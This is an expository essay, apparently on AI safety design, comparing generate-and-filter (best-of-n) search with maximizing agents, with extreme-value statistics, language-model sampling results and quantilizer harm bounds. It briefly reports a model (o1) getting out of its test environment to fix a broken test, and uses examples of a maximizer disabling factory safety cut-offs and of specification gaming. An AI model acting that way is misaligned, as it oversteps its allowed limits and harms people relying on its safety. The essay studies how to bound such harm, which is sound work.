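# Generate-and-filter search as a substitute for maximizing agents where payoffs are convex

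## Convex payoffs and the case for maximizing agents

Generate-and-filter search solves a problem by producing many candidate solutions, scoring each with a test, and keeping the one that scores best. Chemists look for drugs this way, and people can use language models this way by asking for many answers and keeping one. The main alternative is a maximizing agent, which chooses its actions over time to make some quantity as large as it can, without ever stopping at a given level. Safety researchers care which of these developers build, because an agent that pushes one quantity without limit has no reason to spare anything that the quantity leaves out. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of work on a milder design, gives the example of an agent that sets out to make money on the stock market and crashes the market in the process.

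Some fields still seem to need maximizing agents. In drug discovery, venture capital and much of science, a few results account for most of the value, so a system that stops at decent results produces little of it.

### Why spread is worth paying for

A payoff is convex when it rises faster and faster as performance improves. Suppose the quality of a piece of work is scored from 0 to 10 and each extra point doubles what the work is worth, so that quality q earns 2^q. One strategy delivers quality 5 every time and earns 32. Another delivers quality 2 half the time and quality 8 the other half. Its average quality is also 5, but it earns either 4 or 256, for an average of 130, about four times as much. About 98% of that comes from the quality-8 work.

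| Quality delivered (equal chances) | Average quality | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| always 5 | 5 | 32 |
| 4 or 6 | 5 | 40 |
| 3 or 7 | 5 | 68 |
| 2 or 8 | 5 | 130 |
| 0 or 6 | 3 | 32.5 |

In the last row, a strategy that averages only quality 3 but swings three steps either way has a slightly higher average payoff than a steady 5. Someone facing this payoff function should therefore be willing to give up very slightly more than two steps of average quality to get that swing.

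The general rule behind the table is Jensen's inequality. For any convex function g and any random quantity X, E[g(X)] ≥ g(E[X]), which means the average of the payoffs is at least the payoff of the average. The textbook page *Jensen's Inequality* defines a convex function as one whose graph lies below the straight line between any two of its points. For the curve 2^q, the line from quality 2 to quality 8 has a height of 130 at quality 5, which is the average payoff of a coin toss between the two ends. The curve itself has a height of 32 there, so the spread in quality adds 98 to the average payoff. Where payoffs flatten out as quality rises, as they plausibly do in aircraft maintenance, the inequality reverses, and steady work has a higher average payoff than variable work of the same average quality.

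Jensen's inequality concerns average payoffs, though, and a high average is little help to someone who can't withstand the bad draws. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses Brennan and Lo's model, in which selection among copies of an AI agent favours whatever behaviour maximizes the population's long-run growth. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next. If the payoffs above are growth factors and every copy has the same luck in a given generation, one good and one bad generation multiply the population by 256 × 4 = 1,024. Two steady generations also multiply it by 32 × 32 = 1,024, so spread no longer has an advantage. Spread regains its advantage if the copies' luck is independent, or if a filter discards failures before they do any damage.

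The shape of a payoff is separate from the preferences of whoever faces it. The essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* classifies agents by how much they value extra resources, so a cautious (concave) person can work in a field with convex payoffs, and many do. In an experiment by the economist Richard Carson and colleagues, participants decided which hypothetical research projects to fund, under financial rewards that favoured the riskier ones. Most still chose the safer projects over those more likely to pay off hugely. People apparently miss some very large payoffs that a less cautious competitor could capture.

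### Maximizers, satisficers and bounded goals

SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that do not maximize, defines a maximizer in *Aspiration-based designs 1 informal introduction*. A maximizer's decision procedure takes an objective function, explicitly searches for the action whose expected value on that function is at least approximately the highest, and outputs that action. The search has to be explicit because, as a footnote points out, one can find a function afterwards that any given action maximizes, so every agent would otherwise count as a maximizer.

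A satisficer instead takes an option that is good enough, like a homeowner who accepts the first offer above a set price. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024) traces the idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who introduced it in 1947 to describe outcomes that both satisfy and suffice.

A bounded goal is one that a system can fully meet, after which it has no reason to do more. SatisfIA gives the example of a climate-managing AI whose goal is to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. The standard example of an unbounded goal is "make as many paperclips as possible."

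However, a cap on utility does not by itself make a system stop. *Task goal*, an entry on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), illustrates this with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broomstick has to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full by one o'clock and 0 if it is not. No outcome has higher utility than a full cauldron, but a broomstick that maximizes expected utility tries to maximize the probability that the cauldron is full. That probability never quite reaches 1, because the broomstick's cameras or memory might be faulty. Another bucket always raises it slightly, so the broomstick keeps pouring and the workshop floods.

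The entry's remedy is to change the decision rule so that the broomstick accepts any plan that gives at least a 95% chance of a cauldron at least 90% full, carries out that plan, and stops. This is better, but a plan that floods the workshop also passes the test. *Aspiration-based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* points out more generally that if an agent's goal is to get "at least" some amount, maximizing would equally satisfy the goal, so SatisfIA's basic design aims at a specific value. MIRI adds that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since that is a very effective way to get a good enough result. Whether a system stops therefore depends on both its goal and the rule it uses to pick actions.

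### Three things that "bounded" can mean

Writers on AI use "bounded" for goals, for abilities and for scope, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

- A bounded goal, as above, can be fully met.
- Bounded ability means limited information, time or computing power. Simon called the resulting behaviour bounded rationality, and *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, which cannot optimize over all possible futures and so look for a course of action that seems adequate.
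- Bounded scope limits what the system touches. One call to a language model might yield one candidate, keep no memory afterwards and do nothing in the world.

An agent can have little ability and still have a limitless goal. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) models this with a single parameter, β, for how much information an agent can process. At β = 0 the agent acts purely from habit. As β grows without limit, it becomes the perfect maximizer of economics textbooks, and real agents fall in between. In this model, a bounded agent differs from a maximizer only in its processing capacity, so more computing power closes the gap.

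A system can be limited in scope without being limited in ability. A chess program, for example, plays to win as hard as it can but acts only on a board. The generator in a generate-and-filter search (whatever produces the candidates) is limited mainly in scope. It may be extremely able, as when a frontier language model is used only to write one proof. Limits on scope are more useful to build on because they last as long as designers keep them in place, whereas progress in AI weakens limits on ability every year. *Task AGI*, another Alignment Forum entry, adds that a system whose jobs are limited in scope need not be as powerful as possible, so its designers could in principle limit its power to what those jobs require.

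### From convex payoffs to maximizing agents

With these terms in place, the case for expecting maximizing agents runs as follows:

1. In convex domains, most of the value lies in the upper tail, among the few best results.
2. Reaching the upper tail takes strong optimization.
3. Strong optimization takes an agent with an unbounded goal.

So competition in convex domains favours agents with unbounded goals.

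Premise 1 is close to true by definition, once the payoff is steep enough and results vary enough. For premise 2, there is testimony from AI safety researchers, who have good reason to want a gentler alternative. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers agents that optimize less hard, such as satisficers and quantilizers, which choose at random among the top-ranked options. It predicts a significant loss of performance, because the restriction weakens all of an agent's planning and execution, and it does not expect the method to be worth its drawbacks. Convex payoffs would make that loss larger. In the example above, a satisficer that accepts quality 5 earns 32 and may miss a result worth 256.

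The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which has patchier support. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the classical reasoning. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each trade around the cycle and end up poorer, so over time competition may select for agents that look like maximizers, whatever their designers intended. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern supports this reasoning. It shows that an agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy four consistency axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Levine adds that reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, scores actions with a numerical reward and so builds in an explicit objective.

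*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a more practical version of the case, arguing that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. It also notes that AI companies build agents on purpose because customers want them.

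But an agent can be consistent and still have a bounded utility function. For example, a utility function that equals 1 when a report is finished and 0 otherwise satisfies all four axioms. The engineer Eric Drexler made an early objection of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he argued that even trivial agents can meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and that high intelligence does not imply the pursuit of broad goals. The cauldron example weakens this reply somewhat, since a maximizer with a capped utility may keep trying to make success more certain unless effort lowers its utility. A system's training is also an unreliable guide to its goals because, as Levine notes, systems trained on a reward often do not adopt that reward as their own objective.

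The larger gap in premise 3 is that competition selects for results. A company that wants a better molecule pays for the molecule and does not much care how it was found. Competition will select for an unbounded goal inside the supplier only if no other kind of system can deliver equally good molecules at a similar price.

### Generating and filtering instead

Those who propose generate-and-filter search as an alternative to maximizing agents accept premises 1 and 2, that the value is in the tail and that getting there takes strong optimization, but deny premise 3. In their proposal, the strength comes from generating many candidates and choosing among them, so the generator itself can have a modest aim. Drexler defends a broader version, in which advanced AI consists of many services that each perform some task, and agents are one product among others rather than what drives progress. In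 his later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, competing generative models propose plans, people choose among the plans with advice from other AI systems, and separate units carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets. This arrangement is modeled on ordinary institutions, which already divide work among planning teams, decision-makers and operating units.

The simplest form of the procedure needs much less apparatus. Suppose a programmer wants a faster sorting routine. The generator, here a language model, writes 200 versions, each in a fresh call with no access to the others. The filter runs every version on test data, discards those that sort incorrectly and scores the rest by speed. The programmer reads the fastest version and decides whether to use it. Each call had the bounded task of writing one routine that works and did not have to aim for the fastest routine possible.

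If the candidates are y₁, …, yₙ and s is the score, the search returns the yᵢ with the largest s(yᵢ). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes this as a Monte Carlo search, meaning a search by random sampling. The search maximizes only over a finite list of completed candidates and stops when the list ends, whereas a maximizing agent ranks courses of action in the world and can always look for another one.

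A larger n makes the search optimize harder. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two ends of the range. At n = 1, the user gets the generator's ordinary output. At large n, the search concentrates on high-scoring answers that the generator rarely gives, as premise 2 requires, but the score can keep rising after the true quality of the answers has begun to fall.

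Three forms of the procedure are in wide use. One-round screening tests each member of a fixed collection once, such as a library of chemical compounds. The method is older than computers. In 1829, the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held the Rainhill Trials to find the best locomotive among rival designs, some well tested and others more innovative and more likely to fail. Best-of-n sampling instead draws n new candidates independently from a generator, usually a language model, and keeps the one with the highest score.

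Evolutionary search repeats the selection, generating each new batch from the survivors of the last. Cross-entropy optimization is similar. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* describes it as scoring a sample of proposed solutions, shifting the sampling distribution toward the top few percent, and sampling again. Because each round builds on the last, both methods can find designs that the original generator would almost never have produced in a single draw.

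## How good the best of n candidates is

Generate-and-filter search can replace a maximizing agent only if drawing more candidates yields some with high enough values. We assume for now that the filter is perfect, so its score always equals the true value, and that the n candidates are drawn independently from one generator. The search then returns the best candidate, whose value is the largest of n random draws. How large that value is depends mostly on the upper tail of the base distribution, which is the generator's distribution of candidates before any selection.

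### How fast the best candidate improves

Let F(x) be the probability that a single candidate has quality x or less. All n candidates fall at or below x with probability F(x)^n, so the best one tends to lie near the level that one candidate in n exceeds. That level solves 1 − F(x) = 1/n. Three common distributions give three rates of growth:

- If quality is normal (bell-shaped) with average 0 and standard deviation 1, the chance of exceeding x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), and the best of n lies near √(2 ln n).
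- If quality is exponential, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), and the best of n grows with ln n.
- If quality has a Pareto tail, the chance of exceeding x is x^(−1/γ), and the best of n grows as n^γ. The number γ is the tail index, and a larger γ means a heavier tail.

The square-root formula is a rough guide. At n = 1,000 it gives 3.72, while the true average is 3.24. The table shows the true averages, in standard deviations above the generator's own average.

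| Candidates | Normal | Exponential | Pareto, γ = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.19 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 14.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 8.79 | 38.7 |

Going from 10 to 10,000 candidates raises the quality of the best one by only 2.3 standard deviations if quality is normally distributed, but by 37 standard deviations if it follows a Pareto distribution.

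Investment returns probably look more like the Pareto column. In *Economies of Extremes*, de Treville, Petty and Wager (2014) studied a venture-capital firm that evaluated about 700 deals over 11 years and invested in 35. The firm turned away another 66 interesting deals because its staff were too busy. From the returns on companies' first stock-market listings, they estimated a tail index γ of 0.4. Evaluating α times as many deals should multiply the value of the best ones by α^γ, so evaluating 9% more deals would have added about 3.5%. On an average venture-capital portfolio of $151 million, that is about $5 million, more than enough to pay for extra staff. The estimate assumes that the neglected deals were as good as the evaluated ones, which cannot be confirmed from the firm's records.

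### What a convex payoff changes

Now suppose that quality is normal with average 5 and standard deviation 1, and keep the earlier doubling payoff of 2^q.

| Candidates | Average payoff of the best | Gain per extra draw since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41 | |
| 10 | 100 | 7 |
| 100 | 190 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 310 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 470 | 0.018 |

Each tenfold increase in draws adds more value than the last (about 60, then 90, 120 and 160), but each single draw adds less. Raman, Asi and Kale (2025) prove in *ABoN* that, for any distribution with a finite average, each new draw raises the expected best by no more than the previous draw did. This is because a new draw helps only if it beats the best so far, which never falls. The proof applies to payoffs as well as to quality, so even with a steeply convex payoff, the thousandth draw cannot be worth more on average than the tenth.

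A convex payoff slows the decline. If quality is exponentially distributed with a mean of one point and the payoff doubles with each point, the payoff has a Pareto tail with γ = ln 2, or about 0.69. Ten times as many draws then multiply the value of the best by almost five. How deep a search should go therefore depends on both the tail of the quality distribution and the steepness of the payoff.

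### How many draws a better generator is worth

If the quality of a generator's candidates is normally distributed, the expected quality of the best of n is μ + σ·m(n), where μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation and m(n) is the figure in the normal column above. A developer can raise this expected quality by improving the average, widening the spread or drawing more candidates.

Suppose a rival's generator is one standard deviation better on average. To match the best of the rival's n draws, the weaker generator needs about 11 times as many draws at n = 10, 26 times as many at n = 100, 53 times as many at n = 1,000, and close to 100 times as many at n = 10,000. The multiple grows because the normal tail thins out faster further from the mean. Comparing average payoffs under the doubling rule gives nearly the same multiples.

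When quality is normally distributed, drawing more candidates is a poor way to make up for a weak generator. When quality is exponentially distributed, a search can make up for a deficit of one standard deviation in average quality by drawing about 2.7 times as many candidates, however many it already draws. With the Pareto tail in the table, a search that already draws 1,000 candidates needs only about 17% more to make up the same deficit. In very heavy-tailed fields, looking at more candidates can be more worthwhile than making the typical candidate slightly better.

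At n = 1,000, widening the spread of candidate quality by 31% improves the best candidate as much as raising the average by one standard deviation. A generator that often fails badly can therefore still be the right choice if it occasionally produces something remarkable and the filter is good.

The owner of the better generator can also draw 1,000 candidates. Their best candidate is then one standard deviation better, and under the doubling payoff each extra draw is worth twice as much as one from the weaker generator. Draws and skill are therefore complements as well as substitutes. A competitor with a strong generator has more reason to sample heavily than one with a weak generator, and generate-and-filter search does not remove the incentive to build stronger generators.

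### Candidates that resemble one another

Real candidates are rarely independent. Several answers from one language model may all rest on the same misreading of the question, and a chemical library may contain thousands of variants of one molecule.

Suppose the quality of candidate i is √ρ·C + √(1 − ρ)·Eᵢ, where C is shared by all the candidates, Eᵢ is specific to candidate i, and ρ is the correlation between any two candidates' qualities. If C and the Eᵢ are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each candidate's quality has the same distribution. Selection cannot improve C, because it is the same for every candidate, so the expected gain is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the candidates were independent.

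At a correlation of 0.5, the best of 1,000 candidates is 2.29 standard deviations above average, which matches the best of 56 independent candidates. At a correlation of 0.9, the best of 1,000 is about as good as the best of four independent ones.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) borrows a rule from survey statistics that n attempts with correlation ρ are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones for estimating a model's average accuracy. Finding the best candidate has no fixed ceiling, because the Eᵢ keep producing new extremes as n grows. At a correlation of 0.5, the ceiling for estimation is two independent attempts, far below the 56 that count for the maximum.

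### Coverage sets the ceiling

Many tasks, such as proving a theorem, have a clear line between success and failure. If each independent draw succeeds with probability p, then n draws include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of success. If p is zero, the chance of success stays zero however many draws are made.

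Coverage is the probability that the base distribution gives to good results, which here is p. It is very sensitive to the generator's skill. Suppose quality is normally distributed and success means a quality at least five standard deviations above the mean. The generator then succeeds about once in 3.5 million draws. A generator whose mean is one standard deviation higher meets the same threshold about once in 32,000 draws, or 110 times as often.

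When there are many good answers, coverage needs a more general definition. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) starts with a desired distribution of answers. It divides each answer's probability under that distribution by its probability under the generator, then averages this ratio over answers drawn from the desired distribution. A high number means poor coverage. If only one answer is desired and the generator gives it probability p, the number is 1/p, which is also the average number of draws needed to find it. The paper proves that when the score contains errors, the worst-case loss of any method that only samples and scores grows with the square root of this number.

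A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so p is seldom exactly zero. But a p of one in a trillion is effectively zero for someone who can make only 10,000 draws. Unlike independent draws, evolutionary search can sometimes get around this limit.

Correlation between attempts lowers coverage below what the average success rate suggests. Suppose a model solves half of all problems with probability 0.2 per attempt and can never solve the other half. Its average success rate per attempt is 0.1. With ten independent attempts at that rate, at least one would succeed 65% of the time, but the model solves only 45% of problems in ten attempts because it always fails on half of them. Bay and Yearick prove that the formula 1 − (1 − s)^n, with s as the average success rate, always overstates the result when problems differ in this way. They also find that a language model's attempts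 at any one problem are close to independent, so the correlation comes almost entirely from differences between problems.

*Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests one remedy, a penalty that makes a model's samples less alike. The benefit should be greatest on hard problems. If a is the accuracy of a single sample, a small rise in a raises the chance of success in K samples by K(1 − a)^(K−1) times as much. With ten samples, this multiplier is 10 when a is near zero and one hundred-millionth when a is 0.9. The results fit that pattern. On 61 grade-school math problems that ordinary sampling never solved, the penalty raised the success rate by 54 percentage points, while problems with a single-sample accuracy above 35% gained nothing. Some of the 54 points may be luck, since a fresh batch of ordinary samples might have solved a few of those problems too. On a harder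 set of math problems, the corresponding gain was 17 points.

### Repeated sampling of language models

The best-known measurements, now old, come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem and recorded the share of problems with at least one correct answer. Researchers call this share pass@n, or sometimes coverage. It depends on both the number of draws and the base distribution.

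One test used real bug reports from software projects, and test suites checked each attempted fix. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which had probably trained on less code, solved none of these problems with 10,000 attempts.

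Brown and colleagues counted an answer to a math problem as correct if its final number was right, so some correct answers could have been lucky guesses. They checked 105 of a Llama model's solutions to grade-school problems that had been counted as correct and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them.

The gains from sampling follow a surprisingly regular curve. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that on any single problem the failure rate, (1 − p)^n, falls exponentially. Averaged over a set of problems, however, failure falls only as a power of n, or n^(−b). (Strictly, the law describes the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is close to the failure rate once the model solves most problems.)

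Their explanation is that problems differ enormously in p. After n attempts, a model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/n and failed those with p well below it, so the average failure rate roughly tracks the share of problems with p below 1/n. If that share shrinks as (1/n)^b, the average failure rate does too. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this distribution of very hard problems is sufficient for a power law and, under mild conditions, also necessary. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law from the spread of difficulty. If b is 0.5, cutting failures to a tenth takes 100 times as many attempts, even though the failure rate on each individual problem falls exponentially.

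Predicting the success rate at many attempts from only a few attempts per problem is risky. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show that two sets of problems can produce identical results at n attempts per problem and very different results at larger numbers, however many problems one tests. They calculated the range of failure rates at 1,000 attempts that would be consistent with Brown and colleagues' data. With 16 attempts per problem, the highest possible rate was 1.5 times the lowest in the best of four cases and over 2,600 times the lowest in the worst. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty was much smaller, about 3% on the math problems.

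The same data contain 140 competition programming problems, and on 87 of them Llama-3-70B-Instruct had no success in about 10,000 attempts each. That result is consistent with a p of one in 100,000 as well as a p of zero, so these data can't be used to determine how many of the 87 the model would solve with more attempts.

Brown and colleagues also compare repeated draws from weaker models with fewer draws from stronger ones. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total. A single attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51, and one with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39. With equal computing budgets, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat the 70-billion-parameter version on three sets of math problems, but the larger model almost always did better on competition programming. This is what we would expect from coverage, since many draws from a weaker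 model are a good use of a budget only if the model has a reasonable chance on each one.

Within a model family, their curves had nearly the same shape when plotted against the logarithm of n, with the curves for better models shifted to the left, so using a better model had about the same effect as multiplying the number of draws by a constant. This would happen if the better model multiplied p by the same factor on every hard problem. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds a stronger effect on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, where the gain from extra samples gets steeper as training compute grows. The two results differ on how much skill and sampling reinforce each other, but neither suggests that sampling makes skill unnecessary.

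All of these curves assume that someone can recognize the correct answer. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested models that locate items on a computer screen. Drawing eight samples raised the share of tasks with at least one correct answer by 5 to 11 points, but a simple method of choosing among the samples gained almost nothing.

### How many candidates to draw

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for RAND's work on US Air Force research policy, Nelson (1959) argued that funding several competing projects for the same purpose makes most sense when the advance sought is large, the best approach is uncertain, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. The Air Force could then run several projects through the cheap early stages and pay for full development of only one. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) adds that more approaches are worth funding when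 each is less likely to succeed and the benefits of success are greater.

*An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing* (Dahan and Mendelson, 2001) gives a formula for how many concepts a product designer should test at once. If the distribution of profits has a thin tail, the profit from the best of n concepts grows as b ln n, where b measures how much profits vary. One more test adds about b/n, which equals the cost of a test, c, when n = b/c. The designer should therefore run b/c tests and spend b in total, regardless of what each test costs.

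Heavy tails change this. In the version that de Treville and colleagues restate, the best number of tests is proportional to (1/c)^(1/(1−γ)), where c is the cost of a test. At γ = 0.4, halving that cost more than triples the number of tests worth running and raises total spending by about 59%. So when payoffs are convex enough to create a heavy tail, cheaper tests should make people spend more on search.

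Testing one candidate at a time saves money because the search can stop early. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, models this search as opening closed boxes, each with an unknown reward and a fee for opening it. The searcher keeps only the best reward found. Each box has a reservation price, the sure reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between stopping and opening just that box. If opening takes no time, the reservation price z satisfies c = E[max(X − z, 0)], where c is the fee and X is the reward. The optimal rule is to open the box with the highest reservation price next, and to stop once the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

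When every draw comes from the same generator, the rule is to stop at the first candidate above a fixed level. If quality is normally distributed and value is proportional to quality, a fee of one hundredth of a standard deviation per draw puts that level at 1.94 standard deviations above average. The search then takes about 38 draws on average.

Weitzman's example shows why options with widely spread payoffs deserve priority. A company can research two technologies and will use at most one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55 with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. With interest at 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. But the company should research omega first, because its reservation price is about 58 and alpha's is about 56. The company can skip alpha if omega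 succeeds and can still research it if omega fails. An option's reservation price doesn't depend on how bad its poor outcomes are, since the searcher never has to keep them.

Weitzman's rule does not account for parallel search or for learning about one box from another. Language models allow both, since they can produce hundreds of answers at once and a few early answers show how hard a question is. Raman and colleagues use this to divide a fixed budget among several prompts. In their illustration, each draw has a 95% chance of solving one question and a 5% chance of solving the other. Giving each question 25 draws solves 1.72 questions on average. Giving each 10 draws first, then spending the remaining 30 on any question still unsolved, raises this to 1.87.

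Human groups face the same choices. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2009) asked 44 product-design students to invent products for other students to buy. In one condition, groups of four worked together for 30 minutes. In the other, called hybrid, the members worked alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20. Panels of business students and potential customers rated the 443 ideas on a ten-point scale.

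The hybrid groups produced about three times as many ideas, and their average idea was better by 0.25 to 0.35 points. The spread in quality was about the same in both conditions. The conditions differed more in the quality of their top five ideas than in average quality, as the theory of extremes predicts. Working together led people to build on one another's ideas, but the ideas they produced this way were no better than the rest.

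Each group then picked its five best ideas, and much of the hybrid groups' advantage disappeared. The hybrid groups' picks were still better according to potential customers, but not clearly better according to the business students. In both conditions, the correlation between a group's ranking of its ideas and the judges' ranking was below 0.2.

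## Limits on harm: quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

The candidates in the previous section differed only in quality. Some candidates also do damage that the score misses, like a fast program with a security hole. Nobody can list all such candidates in advance, so a useful limit on harm has to hold even when we don't know which ones are harmful. Generate-and-filter search has such a limit, although it weakens as the search gets deeper.

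### How a quantilizer works

The idea comes from the quantilizer, the milder design that Jessica Taylor proposed at MIRI in 2015. A quantilizer needs a base distribution over actions, a utility function that ranks them, and a fraction q. It chooses an action in three steps:

1. Rank every action by expected utility.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their combined base probability reaches q.
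3. Draw one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

At q = 1, a quantilizer samples from the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it picks the best action the base distribution can produce. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them, which makes the quantilizer a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

Suppose the actions are plans for raising a factory's output, listed here from highest output to lowest.

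| Plan | Base distribution | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Maximizer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disable the safety cut-offs | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Buy a faster machine | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| Reorganize the line | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Add a night shift | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The utility function depends only on output, so the maximizer always disables the cut-offs. The quantilizer disables them one time in ten, which is still ten times the rate under the base distribution.

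### The guarantee, and the sense in which it is optimal

Let p(a) be the base probability of action a and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Dividing the kept probabilities by q makes them sum to 1, so Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action. Any outcome of those actions therefore also becomes at most 1/q times as likely. If c(a) ≥ 0 is the harm that action a does, then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a) = E_p[c]/q.

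A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution for q = 0.1, and at most 100 times for q = 0.01. The proof does not depend on the values of c, so the limit holds even for harms that nobody has thought of.

The quantilizer also gets the most expected utility of any strategy with this guarantee. Suppose we know only that the base distribution's expected harm is at most k. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the action whose probability a strategy has raised by the largest factor. To keep expected harm to at most k/q whatever the harm function is, a strategy must therefore raise no action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. The quantilizer does best under that cap because it multiplies the actions' probabilities by 1/q, in order from the highest utility down, until they sum to 1.

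This result does not determine which q to use, and it assumes that the utility function's omissions are harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers the case where the omissions can also be benefits. If hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. For example, ordinary human actions might have huge good and bad side effects that cancel on average, and selection could keep the bad ones and lose the good. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or plain maximization.

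Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, each with a flawed reward. In pinball, for instance, a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations, so they only approximated the theory. They beat the reward-maximizing agents on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot task, with q = 0.01, but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only one of the three tasks where the theory gives a guarantee.

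### Best-of-n sampling has the same cap

GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference entry, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Ranking every possible action is usually infeasible. Best-of-n sampling ranks only n candidates, and it has a similar guarantee because it can only return a candidate it drew. If a single draw is harmful with probability p, the chance of drawing any harmful candidate is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. This bound holds for any filter, even one that an adversary designed.

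Let v be a candidate's score quantile, the share of the base distribution that scores below it, and ignore ties. The best of n candidates falls below quantile v with probability exactly v^n. Differentiating gives n·v^(n−1), the factor by which selection changes the probability of a candidate at quantile v. Since v is at most 1, this factor never exceeds n.

| Score quantile | Change in probability at n = 1,000 |
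| --- | --- |
| 50% | practically eliminated |
| 99% | × 0.04 |
| 99.9% | × 368 |
| 99.99% | × 905 |
| 100% | × 1,000 |

Only the top 0.7% of candidates become likelier at all.

A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap as best-of-n but achieves slightly higher average quality, because it raises the probability of every candidate in its top fraction by the full factor of n. If quality is normally distributed, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 averages 3.37 standard deviations above the mean, against 3.24 for best-of-1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyses a procedure called rewind-and-repeat, which draws candidates until one passes a fixed threshold. If a fraction q of candidates would pass, this procedure is a quantilizer and takes 1/q draws on average.

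### Measuring the shift with KL divergence

Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far a search departs from its generator. If π is the distribution of the search's results and p is the base distribution, the divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/p(y)) over results y drawn from π. This is how much evidence, on average, a result of the search provides that it came from the search rather than from a single draw from p.

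For best-of-n, the factor π(y)/p(y) is n·v^(n−1). The average of ln v is −1/n, so the average logarithm of the factor, which is the divergence, is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This equals 1.4 at n = 10, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 12.8 at n = 1,000,000. The divergence grows roughly as ln n, which makes ln n a natural measure of selection pressure.

Many papers have treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. Suppose a generator has two equally likely outputs and the filter prefers one of them. No number of draws can more than double the probability of the preferred output, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each output is so rare that n draws almost never repeat one, as with long texts. It overstates the divergence for a question like "What is the capital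 of France?", where most draws give the same answer.

A small divergence is a weaker safeguard than a cap on every probability. If a system behaves exactly like its generator except that it raises the chance of one disaster from one in a million to one in a hundred, that disaster becomes 10,000 times as likely. Yet the divergence is only about 0.08, far less than that of best-of-10, because divergence is an average and the disaster is still too rare to contribute much to it.

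### One harmful candidate in a million

Suppose one candidate in a million is harmful. Best-of-1,000 then returns a harmful candidate in at most one run in a thousand. How close it comes to that limit depends on the scores:

- If harmful candidates always score highest, the search returns one whenever it draws one, which happens in 0.09995% of runs.
- If scores have nothing to do with harm, the rate stays at one in a million.
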